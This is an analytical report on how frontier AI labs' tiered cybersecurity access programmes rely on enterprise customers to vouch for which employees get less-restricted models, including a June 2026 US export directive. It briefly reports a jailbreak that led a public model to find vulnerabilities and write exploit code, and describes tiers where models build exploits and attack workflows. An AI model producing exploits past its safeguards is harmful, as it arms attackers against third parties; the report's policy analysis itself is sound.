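# Delegating User Verification to Enterprise Customers in Tiered Frontier Model Access

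## What does it mean for a company to vouch for its staff?

In a trusted access programme, an AI lab gives approved users capabilities, or a lower rate of refusals, that ordinary accounts do not get. The best-known programmes concern cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a pilot that has since grown into a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic's counterpart, the *Cyber Verification Program*, moved from one level of access to three in October 2026. These levels, or access tiers, differ in the work they permit and the conditions they set, and the most permissive generally accept only organisations.

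The lab usually examines the organisation, which then chooses which of its employees get access. When the lab relies on that choice, the organisation is vouching for them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) described selective access as a new centre of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders may use the strongest tools. Vouching gives part of that power to whoever administers the organisation's account.

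Suppose a bank has 40,000 employees, thirty of whom form a red team that attacks the bank's own systems to find weak points before a criminal does. The team wants a model to write a working exploit for a flaw in the bank's payment software, but the ordinary version keeps refusing, so the bank applies for access to a less restricted one. The lab confirms that the bank exists and runs a serious security operation, then approves it. This check narrows the possible users from anyone with an internet connection to the bank's 40,000 employees. The bank is responsible for limiting access to the thirty people on the red team.

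### Why the answer depends on who is asking

A request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code reads the same whether the sender plans to patch the code or to break in through it. OpenAI used this example when it launched its pilot, and conceded that restrictions meant to prevent harm had got in the way of good-faith work. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) places such requests in a "grey zone". Its main example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. A safeguard that judges only the text can't tell the two apart, so it either refuses the researcher or lets an attacker split a plainly harmful question into innocent-looking ones and collect the answers.

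Asking users to explain themselves does not settle the matter, because anyone can claim to be a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems at the owner's request). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, accepts that the model typically cannot verify such claims. It recommends that the model imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. Under this approach, the model should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to hurt others.

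Suppose a share p of the senders would misuse the answer, each causing damage H, while every honest sender gains B. Answering everybody does more good than harm only if (1 − p)B > pH, or p < B/(B + H). If H is a thousand times B, the limit is roughly one malicious sender in a thousand. This calculation is greatly simplified, since nobody can measure H for an exploit in advance and some attackers would find the same help elsewhere. Still, it makes clear that the purpose of checking users is to lower p. A rule about who may send the request can lower p a great deal, though never to zero, because even a red team can have a dishonest or careless member. Better wording in the request does little to lower p, since an attacker can copy it.

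The labs now include the user in their accounts of risk. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) attributes risk to the model, the person using it, the trust signals around that person and the level of access. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) splits access review into two policies, one on which uses justify access to a dangerous capability and another on whether the user is trustworthy and is who they claim to be. The bank's red team needs to steer the model directly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the riskiest behaviour occurs with this kind of access, whereas a product that returns only a finished patch leaves much less room for misuse.

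### Four questions inside the word "verification"

When people say that a lab has "verified" a user, they may mean any of four things, and confirming one does not confirm the others.

1. Identity: is this a real person whose name somebody has established?
2. Attribute: does the person have the quality on which access depends?
3. Task: has someone with authority over the target permitted this particular job?
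4. Presence: is the person at the keyboard the one whom the bank approved?

An attribute is a fact about a user, such as employer, role, team, certification or nationality. The answer to one question can change while the answers to the others stay the same. If a tester with a valid passport and a penetration-testing certificate moves to the lending department, the identity and certificate are still valid, but the tester is no longer on the team. Another tester might stay on the team but use the model on a competitor's website without permission. A third might leave a laptop unlocked at lunch, so that someone else could use it.

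| Question | What the lab can see | What the employer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A passport and a selfie, if it asks for them | The personnel file, and colleagues who know the person |
| Attribute | Public certification registers, published research, an email domain | Current team and role, the result of a background check |
| Task | The wording of the request, perhaps the name of a target | The written permission, with its scope and dates |
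| Presence | The account or key, the network address, the pattern of use | Who holds the device and who was working that day |

Identity is the only question that a lab could answer by itself, and for individual applicants it does. OpenAI requires them to pass an identity check and register a physical security key. OpenAI notes in its troubleshooting guide that verification for enterprise customers may take place at the level of the organisation instead. As a result, OpenAI may know less about each of the bank's thirty testers than about a freelancer on the entry tier, even though the testers' tools can be more permissive.

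The task question is the hardest for a lab, and the two meanings of "authorise" obscure the difficulty. The *Glossary* published by NIST, the US standards institute, defines authorisation as a decision to grant access, usually by evaluating a person's attributes. Security testers also use the word for the system owner's permission to attack. A tester may therefore be authorised to use the model without having permission to attack the server. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, the part of its guidance that covers one organisation's reliance on another's logins, excludes the details of authorisation and access control from its scope. Even the employer may be unable to give full permission, because if the bank's payment software runs on a supplier's machines, the supplier may also have to agree.

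Nobody directly observes whether the account holder is present. NIST defines authentication as proof that someone possesses and controls an authenticator, such as a password or a hardware key, that belongs to an account. Authentication therefore supports only an inference that this person is the account holder, and the inference is reliable only while nobody else can use the authenticator. When the customer comes in through another company's platform, the lab may have less visibility into the user, the environment and the purpose of the request, as OpenAI acknowledges.

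### The chain from the lab to the keyboard

Between the lab's approval and the model's answer stand several parties, each of which takes something on trust from the next:

lab → approved organisation → administrator → employee → API key or software agent

The link between lab and organisation is the most heavily documented. Banks and other regulated firms call checks on a person's identity and risk "know your customer" (KYC); the equivalent for a company is "know your business" (KYB). According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* guide, as of November 2026, an outside firm called Persona contacts the applicant for the KYB check, and OpenAI then assesses eligibility itself. Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number, and for more evidence where the work is offensive. An outsider can compare much of this with public records.

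Other parts of the application are attestations, meaning statements by the customer that a condition is met, which the lab may or may not check. (NIST uses the word more narrowly, for information about a device.) A bank applying on behalf of its red team attests to Anthropic that it has certain security controls, including background checks. It also confirms when it applies that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, though most of the tests have yet to take place. OpenAI warns in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that the identification and use-case details it collects are not expected to prevent all misuse.

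The administrator, the employee whose account can change the organisation's settings, comes next. The bank decided who should have the account's privileges, and the lab recognises them. If the bank chose badly or an intruder takes over the account, every later approval looks just as valid to the lab.

The administrator then gives people access. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes the steps, which are to create a workspace (a separate area within the organisation's account), add "the approved users" to it, and attach the grant that Anthropic issued to the organisation. The lab can see which accounts are in the workspace, but it has only the administrator's word that those users belong to the red team.

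The bank's own login system often carries part of the message. This system is an identity provider, which authenticates employees and reports facts about them to other services. The lab is a relying party, a service that acts on those reports. Under NIST's requirements, the relying party trusts the identity provider to authenticate users and represent their attributes accurately. In an enterprise, the organisation also decides which attributes to release. The lab therefore depends on the bank to choose what information to send and to ensure that it is true.

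The user at the end of the chain may be a program rather than a person. An API key is a secret string that a program attaches to its requests, and OpenAI's enterprise guide allows "approved users or services" to use a key from a project for which the customer has switched on the access. A valid key shows only that the sender has it, not which of the thirty testers started the program, or whether any of them did. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the same difficulty for customer checks in general, which developed around large, identifiable customers with long computing jobs and now have to handle many small requests, often generated by software.

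The link is even less direct with software agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that each agent sign its requests with its own private key. In the paper's simulation with no defence, an outsider without credentials failed only 20% of the time, and only because the model happened to refuse. With the identity check, the outsider failed every time. But an insider with a bad purpose, or anyone with a stolen key, could still produce a valid signature, so the design has separate checks for trust and attestation and a policy check on each tool the agent tries to use.

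So the lab has the most evidence at the top of the chain, where it looks at company documents, and the least at the bottom, where someone asks for an exploit. When a login passes through an intermediary, NIST gives the whole path the lowest assurance level found anywhere along it. By the same logic, a lab's confidence in a particular tester should not exceed its confidence in the administrator who added the tester's name, however thoroughly it has examined the bank.

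### Delegating the check, the decision and the responsibility

To say that a lab "relies on" the bank is still ambiguous, because the lab can hand over three different things.

The lab can delegate the check, so that someone else gathers the facts and the lab decides what to do with them. Persona has this kind of role in OpenAI's process. The "applicant reference" in NIST's glossary has the same kind of role, as a person who can vouch for an applicant's identity or attributes while another party decides on the application.

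An employer that vouches for its staff usually also decides who gets access. Anthropic tells approved customers that they can add people later without reapplying. For the red-team tier, it requires new users to belong to the team named in the application and meet the tier's security requirements, but the bank's administrator decides whether they do. There is good reason to leave this to the employer, which knows who is currently on the team when the lab does not. The weakness is that the employer also wants the work done, and an administrator who refuses a colleague faces the consequences immediately.

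A company can delegate a decision and still be responsible for the outcome. For example, a company that lets a manager hire staff still answers for much of what those staff do. OpenAI makes users responsible for keeping within the approved scope. Under Anthropic's constitution, someone who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the moral responsibility for the resulting harm. Neither arrangement settles what the lab owes an outsider injured by the exploit, or prevents the injury. Correspondent banking, in which one bank handles payments for another bank's customers, raises the same problem.

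Suppose the bank's administrator adds a thirty-first person to the workspace, a developer who sometimes helps the red team and is tired of the model's refusals. This stays within Anthropic's limit of 75 users for the tier. It breaks the rule about the named team, but the administrator is the one who applies that rule. The application gave only an approximate headcount for the team, so Anthropic cannot tell from a list of 31 accounts that one of them should not be there. Anthropic can still monitor and limit what the developer does with the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders preferential access to AI, lists controls on the model's capabilities and monitoring of its use alongside identity checks, and Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw the grant.

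## How do the labs' programmes divide the checking?

The bank's administrator could add a thirty-first person because Anthropic writes the rules for the tier and leaves the bank to apply them to individual employees. OpenAI splits the work similarly, but the two companies differ in what they want to see from an organisation before letting it grant access, and in how freely it can then do so.

### How the programmes developed

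In April 2025 OpenAI introduced Verified Organization, a check that gave developers access to advanced models. An individual had to present a government-issued ID from a supported country, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit slowed down anyone who wanted to open one account after another, but OpenAI could not learn from an ID what the organisation did or who else worked there.

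OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, tying access to cybersecurity work. Individuals could pass an automated identity check, while researchers and teams who needed more permissive models had to express interest in an invitation-only programme. On April 14, OpenAI announced it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered customers in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks. OpenAI did not think it should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wanted objective criteria such as KYC to guide access, and it planned to automate more of the process.

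Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explained that individuals could now verify their identity on a web page, while enterprises could request access for a whole team. Two days after the expansion, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participating organisations, which ranged from open-source security teams to enterprises with very complex computer systems.

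Anthropic was more selective that April. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations it had chosen, so that they could secure their software. It restricted the model because of a leap in hacking ability. A review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws. The Cyber Verification Program, by contrast, lets any organisation apply, so Anthropic has to sort the applicants.

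By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the models respond at each level. When asked for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but it would not run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, built a workflow for attacking the live address and tested it on a local server.

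OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The levels therefore differed mostly in what the model would agree to do. In the published example, the prompt contained the target's address but no evidence that the user had permission to attack it. Much depends at this level on what somebody checked before the user sent the prompt.

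### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Under the rules that Anthropic updated on October 6, 2026, the higher tiers permit more dangerous work and admit fewer people.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detection of attacks, validation of vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
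| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

All three tiers include the same models, and Anthropic changes only the safeguards. It prohibits some uses in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data. Approval affects only cybersecurity safeguards, so a drug company's virologists remain subject to the research biology safeguards even if its red team is approved. Anthropic offers several verification programmes through the same portal, and a company has to apply for each one it wants.

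An owner or administrator of the bank's account must submit any application for Red Team Access, and Anthropic tells other employees not to apply separately. Approval covers one account. A company's accounts for the Claude apps and the Claude Console, the developer platform, count as separate organisations, so a bank that wants the access in both has to apply twice.

The applicant needs a physical photo ID (such as a passport), the bank's registration details, and a phone in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. Anthropic can then check that the person and the company exist. It links the two through the applicant's control of the administrator account and, normally, an email address at the bank's domain.

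The tier determines what the bank must prove next. For Defense Access, the applicant describes the security work and attests to using multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password, and to replacing API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the login must also resist phishing, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in this tier. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program obtains short-lived credentials through the customer's own identity system instead of storing a key.

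Red Team Access requires more attestations. The bank states that its logins resist phishing, that testers use company accounts on company-controlled devices, and that it restricts outgoing network connections. Anthropic's rules do not specify what the background checks must cover.

Anthropic requires documents as well. An in-house team like the bank's has to show that its organisation runs a security programme. An up-to-date outside assessment of its security controls is enough, either a SOC 2 Type II report or a certificate under the ISO/IEC 27001 standard. The bank can instead submit the cybersecurity section of its most recent annual report, or show that it has run a paid bug bounty scheme for at least a year. The bank then names its testing team and the team's lead, and confirms that its tests are permitted. It also needs one sign that the team is competent, which can be members' certifications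 in offensive security, public work such as conference talks, or an internal test report with the sensitive parts removed. A government red team can skip the proof of a security programme but needs the rest.

A penetration-testing firm may have much less to gather, because it needs only one proof in its own name, such as accreditation from the industry body CREST or recent credit for a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a proof can still apply if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive-security certifications, and a contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

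Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval. The default ceiling is 75 users, whether a firm has two certified testers or fifty. Anthropic uses the certificates as evidence about the team and does not require each person who gets access to hold one.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check without the applicant's help. A link to a public registry or certification directory speeds up the review, while a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

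Few organisations need Specialized Access. It is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Operating such a system does not by itself qualify a company. Applicants must show that they are entitled to test these systems and list the activities they can't do with Red Team Access. They attest to all the controls for red teams, plus single sign-on (one company login that opens many services) and managed devices with malware protection.

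Anthropic reviews every application for this tier in collaboration with the US government. Its rules do not specify whether officials only advise or can block an applicant, which matters to a bank outside the United States.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, although high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. It has no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who already qualify for a lower tier get that tier while they wait, and those Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days.

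Even after approval, the bank's testers have no access until the administrator assigns the grant. In the Console, the administrator must assign it to a workspace other than the default one. In Claude Enterprise, the version of the apps for large companies, an owner creates a custom role, selects the groups of employees who should have it, and adds the grant. Employees in those groups then have access.

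Software enforces some of the conditions at this stage. A Red Team workspace stays inactive until the administrator turns API keys off, which is stricter than the attestation about replacing them every week. If the organisation exceeds its limit, every workspace loses the access until the number is back within the limit. Every account administrator counts towards the limit, so with thirty testers and eight administrators, the bank would use 38 of its 75 places. The software would let the administrator fill the other 37, and only the rule about the named team forbids it.

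That rule applies to Red Team and Specialized Access. In Defense Access, the administrator can add as many people as the bank likes, provided they meet the security requirements. Anthropic recommends this tier for security staff and for developers and others who do some security work.

A Team plan can have only Defense Access, which turns on automatically for every user. The company cannot limit it to some users, so at a small software firm the accountant would get the same reduced refusals as the security engineer. Anthropic generally advises against granting access to people outside security and related work, but a firm on this plan has no setting to exclude them.

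### OpenAI's Daybreak

In OpenAI's programme, any employee may start the bank's application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. One approval covers the API and the bank's workspace for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. After Persona's business check, OpenAI decides whether the bank qualifies for Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red or both, and writes to the administrator once it has set up access.

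OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about what counts as proof. It may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities and planned work. It weighs identity, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large contract does not guarantee access. These criteria leave OpenAI more room for judgement, but the bank can't tell from them in advance whether a certificate or test report would be enough.

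Daybreak Blue is for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. OpenAI describes Red as covering exploit development, penetration testing and red teaming, so the bank's thirty testers need Red. The tier also determines which models refuse less. As of late November 2026, OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol only for Red users, so Blue users get the standard ones. Every Red organisation is eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval.

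An employee's access can also depend on an approval that their organisation has but they do not. A user with Blue normally gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. But if the user's organisation has approval for Red, the same Blue setting can bring fewer refusals on that model, according to OpenAI.

Daybreak is off until an owner turns it on. For ChatGPT and Codex, a workspace owner turns it on for particular roles and groups, and OpenAI advises leaving it off in the default settings so that new users don't get it by accident. For the API, an owner of the organisation's API account turns it on for a project, which is a separate area with its own keys. Someone who owns only the project can't change the setting, and the default project is not eligible. The workspace and API settings are independent, so each must be turned on separately.

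Users must also turn on access. In Codex, a tester signed in through ChatGPT must turn on Daybreak before making a request. A program that uses the API must select the tier in the request.

OpenAI suggests that customers test their setup locally by requesting an exploit for the React flaw, almost the same request as in its May comparison. A refusal does not prove that the customer lacks access, since the cause might be a wrong setting or a safeguard that still applies. OpenAI also asks customers to name, before they begin, who will run the first job and who will review it.

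The bank has to enforce single sign-on in each organisation or workspace where it uses Red, so testers log in through the bank's identity provider. For GPT-6 Cyber through the API, OpenAI by default also requires an IP allowlist, which lists the network addresses it will accept requests from. A thief with a stolen key would also have to send requests from one of the bank's addresses. The allowlist doesn't protect against the thirty-first colleague, who already works on the bank's network.

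OpenAI's onboarding guide has no equivalent of Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users. OpenAI's contract terms cover the customer's duties in more detail. They appear in English in *Be om Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Norwegian version of the application form from August 2026. The customer may give access only to its own personnel "with a valid need to access" the programme, and must notify OpenAI of material changes to the information on the form. The terms do not mention background checks. The bank must decide who has a valid need and notice when that person's job changes.

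Both labs limit this access to internal work by default, and a company that wants to serve clients needs a separate arrangement. Government bodies apply to OpenAI through a dedicated form. Contractors who get access under the government terms may use it only for the government work OpenAI approved, not to protect their own company's systems.

### The route for individuals

An independent researcher has no employer to vouch for them, so the lab checks the person directly. Individuals can apply only for the entry tiers, Defense Access at Anthropic and Daybreak Blue at OpenAI. Anthropic asks for a photo ID and may also ask for a selfie, and the access covers only the applicant. OpenAI accepts only adults. It verifies them through Persona, using a government ID, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and signals such as device health, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed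 passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

To keep the account in the same hands after this check, OpenAI requires a paid plan, at least one physical security key and a setting called Advanced Account Security. The setting replaces the password with passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a device or a security key. It also turns off account recovery by email and text message. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) explains that an attacker who had taken over someone's email could otherwise use it to get into the account.

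Daybreak requires a credential that stays on a physical security key, where nobody can copy it, so a passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. The key must also send signed information about its model so that OpenAI can check that it qualifies. Users who turn off the setting, or who no longer have a qualifying key on their account, can lose their approval. They then have to repeat the identity check, and OpenAI does not promise to restore access.

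Published accounts disagree about when this became compulsory. In April, OpenAI set a deadline of June 1, 2026 for individuals using its most permissive models, but it still accepted software passkeys then. Biometric Update later reported that hardware-backed passkeys would be compulsory from September 1, and OpenAI's help page gave the same date in August. On September 1, Yubico (2026), which makes security keys, announced that the requirement had taken effect for all members.

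The current help page gives existing individual users until October 1, 2026 to comply. This is the date to rely on because OpenAI enforces the rule and has replaced its own earlier deadline, though new applicants may have faced the requirement sooner. Yubico's reference to all members was too broad, since organisations follow a separate process. In April, OpenAI let them attest instead that their single sign-on resists phishing.

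Direct checks can go wrong too. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts after correcting a technical issue in its verification process, and told the users to reapply. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. By late November, users might be offered another attempt, but support staff still could not overturn a decision.

The bank's testers could not take this route with their work accounts, because OpenAI does not offer Advanced Account Security on enterprise-managed accounts. The strength of those logins depends on the employer's single sign-on.

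### Which employees does the lab identify?

Both labs have asked for proof of identity from the person who submits a company's application. Anthropic asks for a photo ID, and OpenAI's August form ended with a notice that the submitter would have to pass a check of a government-issued ID. The published rules don't require such proof from anyone else at the company.

The bank also has to give Anthropic the name of its red team lead, and if it relies on certifications, Anthropic may look up the testers who hold them. A lookup can confirm that a certificate exists and whose name is on it, but because Anthropic does not ask the tester for a passport, it does not establish that the person using one of the bank's accounts is the person named on the certificate.

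OpenAI's division of the checking is less clear. The August contract terms cover "specific end user IDs approved by OpenAI", which suggests that OpenAI approves users one by one. The help page from the same month fits this reading, at least for an older model. OpenAI told people who could not find GPT-5.5-Cyber in Codex to check that their specific user account had approval. In the set-up OpenAI described in November, the onboarding confirmation still identifies who can use the models, but a workspace owner switches Daybreak on by role and group, and so in practice controls which employees get it. OpenAI can also approve a user ID without checking the identity of the person behind it.

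Anthropic might therefore have only one passport, the name of the team's lead and a few certificates for the bank's red team of thirty. It would know the other testers only through their accounts. The table compares the two tiers that such a team would use with the route for individuals, under the rules of late 2026.

| What needs checking | Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Individual on an entry tier |
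|---|---|---|---|
| That the company exists | The lab, from registration details | Persona, followed by the lab's own review | Does not apply |
| The applicant's identity | The lab, from a photo ID and possibly a selfie | A government ID check, under the August form | The lab or Persona, from a government ID |
| That the security work is genuine | The lab, from audits, registers, certificates or reports | The lab, in an internal review | The lab, from the application and other signals |
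| Which employees get access | The customer's administrator, within the named team and 75 places | The customer's workspace or API owner, within the approved scope | Nobody else may use it |
| Those employees' identity and background | The customer, which attests to background checks | The customer | Does not apply |
| The security of the login | The customer attests; software blocks workspaces that allow API keys | The customer enforces single sign-on; GPT-6 Cyber's API also needs approved network addresses | OpenAI checks for a hardware key |
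| Permission for each test | The customer | The customer | The user |

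## Why not verify every user directly?

Labs leave employers to verify most enterprise users, though they could check IDs themselves. They already check a freelancer's government ID and could ask each of the bank's thirty testers for one too. Even a red team that filled all 75 places at Anthropic would need only 75 checks. The labs' reasons for delegating are good for some facts about a user and weaker for others. In June 2026 the US government made access depend on nationality, which Anthropic had no quick way to check.

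### The case for relying on employers

Even if the lab checked every tester's passport, it would still rely on the bank to confirm each tester's role, length of employment and permission to attack a particular server. The bank is also the first to know when a tester resigns, and has its own reasons to close that person's account.

These facts are harder to verify at scale than identity is. An automated service can compare thousands of faces with passports, but finding out what someone's job involves usually takes a person who knows the firm. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). If each had filled 75 places, a lab would have had to check 15,000 jobs, and check again whenever someone changed teams. Anthropic's Red Team reviews are already slow, even though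 each covers a whole team rather than one person.

Employees are also less free than freelancers to refuse an ID check, since their jobs may depend on the tool. Some people have reasons to be wary of the firms that do the checking. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that researchers found Persona comparing users' biometric data with government watchlists, and that the chat service Discord then dropped a plan to use Persona for age checks. Anthropic says its contract lets Persona use the data only for verification and to improve fraud prevention. Even so, the bank already has many of the same documents on file, and sending them to another company gives thieves a second place to steal them from.

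Some of the bank's users are programs, such as one that scans the bank's code overnight, and they have no passport or face to check. The lab could identify the person who set up a program, but the bank decides which programs may have an access key, what they work on and who reads the results.

The best counterargument is that a lab can ask the bank about roles and still check identities itself. A direct check would catch an invented employee, or one person using several accounts. It could also help the lab recognise someone it had banned while they worked for a previous employer, which the new employer cannot do. Members of a small red team have already been through background checks, so they would lose little additional privacy. The lab could also require a named person to be responsible for each program. This argument is convincing for the highest tiers, where users are few and an exploit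 could do great damage, but much less so for Defense Access, which has no default limit on users and permits less dangerous work.

### The case against relying on employers

The bank knows more than the lab, but it may not use that knowledge as the lab would like. Suppose the bank is deciding whether to give one more developer access, which would be worth b to the bank. There is a chance p that the developer, or someone who steals the account, causes damage H, and the bank would bear only a share s of that damage. If the bank considers only its own interests, it grants access when b > spH. If it counted the damage to everyone, it would grant access only when b > pH.

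Suppose, using invented figures, that access saves the bank $20,000 a year and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $50,000, more than the savings, so the developer should not have access. But if the bank would bear only a tenth of the damage, it expects to lose $5,000 and approves. The bank's share of the damage, s, depends heavily on the target. Most of the damage falls on the bank if the developer attacks the bank's own payment software, but on others if the target is another company's website.

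Employers also differ in how well they can vouch for their users. A large bank may have a department that closes accounts when people leave, while a four-person testing firm may rely on its founder to remember. Attackers can look for the approved organisation with the weakest checks, so good vouching on average offers limited protection. If 200 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of letting in the wrong person in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 87% (1 − 0.99^200).

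Defenders of delegation can reply that an employer has a lot to lose. The lab can withdraw access from the whole team, so a careless decision about one developer puts thirty testers' work at risk. If the lab would detect misuse with probability d, and losing access would cost the bank L, then the bank approves the developer only if b > p(sH + dL). In the example, the threat of losing access changes the bank's decision once dL exceeds $15 million. If access is worth $20 million to the bank, the threat works only if the lab's monitoring detects more than three-quarters of misuse. Direct ID checks would not remove the danger either, because a dishonest tester usually has a genuine passport.

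Sometimes the doubt is about the organisation itself. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications provider. Asking the provider to vouch for its staff would not resolve that concern, and neither would collecting their passports.

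### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. It released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public, and offered Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case produced code showing how to exploit one.

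The US government learned of the report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Lutnick required a licence to export the Mythos or Fable models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. This included foreign nationals inside the United States and, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted, the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

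Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with Lutnick's order, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not target.

Anthropic could not have solved this by checking where requests came from. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that users did not state their nationality when they registered, that a commercial VPN easily disguises a location, and that a foreign-born engineer in San Francisco still shows a San Francisco location. An American could also have forwarded the model's answers to a foreign colleague.

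An ordinary ID check might not have helped much. As Gizmodo explains, driver's licences in most US states don't show citizenship, and foreigners on visas can get them. Anthropic had added ID checks for some users to its privacy policy on June 8, four days before the letter, and an Anthropic engineer denied that the change was linked to the rollout of the two models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's overview of the dispute, nevertheless presumes that the company changed the policy to comply with the order. The changes would not have applied to the bank, because Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) limits them to consumer accounts.

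The bank would also have had difficulty telling who was using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check API calls, internal tools and autonomous agents as well as direct logins. A foreign employee might use a restricted model unknowingly because a company system passed the request on automatically. Even if the bank knew every tester's nationality, it might not know whose question an internal tool was sending.

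Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*).

The two sides disagreed about whether the jailbreak justified any of this. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, considered the jailbreak grave and accused Anthropic of refusing either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this technique added little to what attackers could already do, but it can't show how much a better technique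 would have added.

In another letter on June 26, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions, including many in the Fortune 500, had access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and Semafor quote the clause that extends the exemption to the listed entities "and their foreign national employees", as well as to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

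If the bank was on the list, a Canadian on its red team could use Mythos 5 without a licence. The clause mentions employees but not contractors, so it is less certain that a Canadian freelancer working for the bank could. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had imposed a rule that nobody could follow without knowing each user's nationality. Within the listed organisations, it now made nationality irrelevant and let employers choose the users. Anthropic still had no quick way to sort its users, so exempting whole organisations may simply have been the fastest way to get the model back to people who defend critical infrastructure. The exemption therefore doesn't prove that officials trusted employers' vetting.

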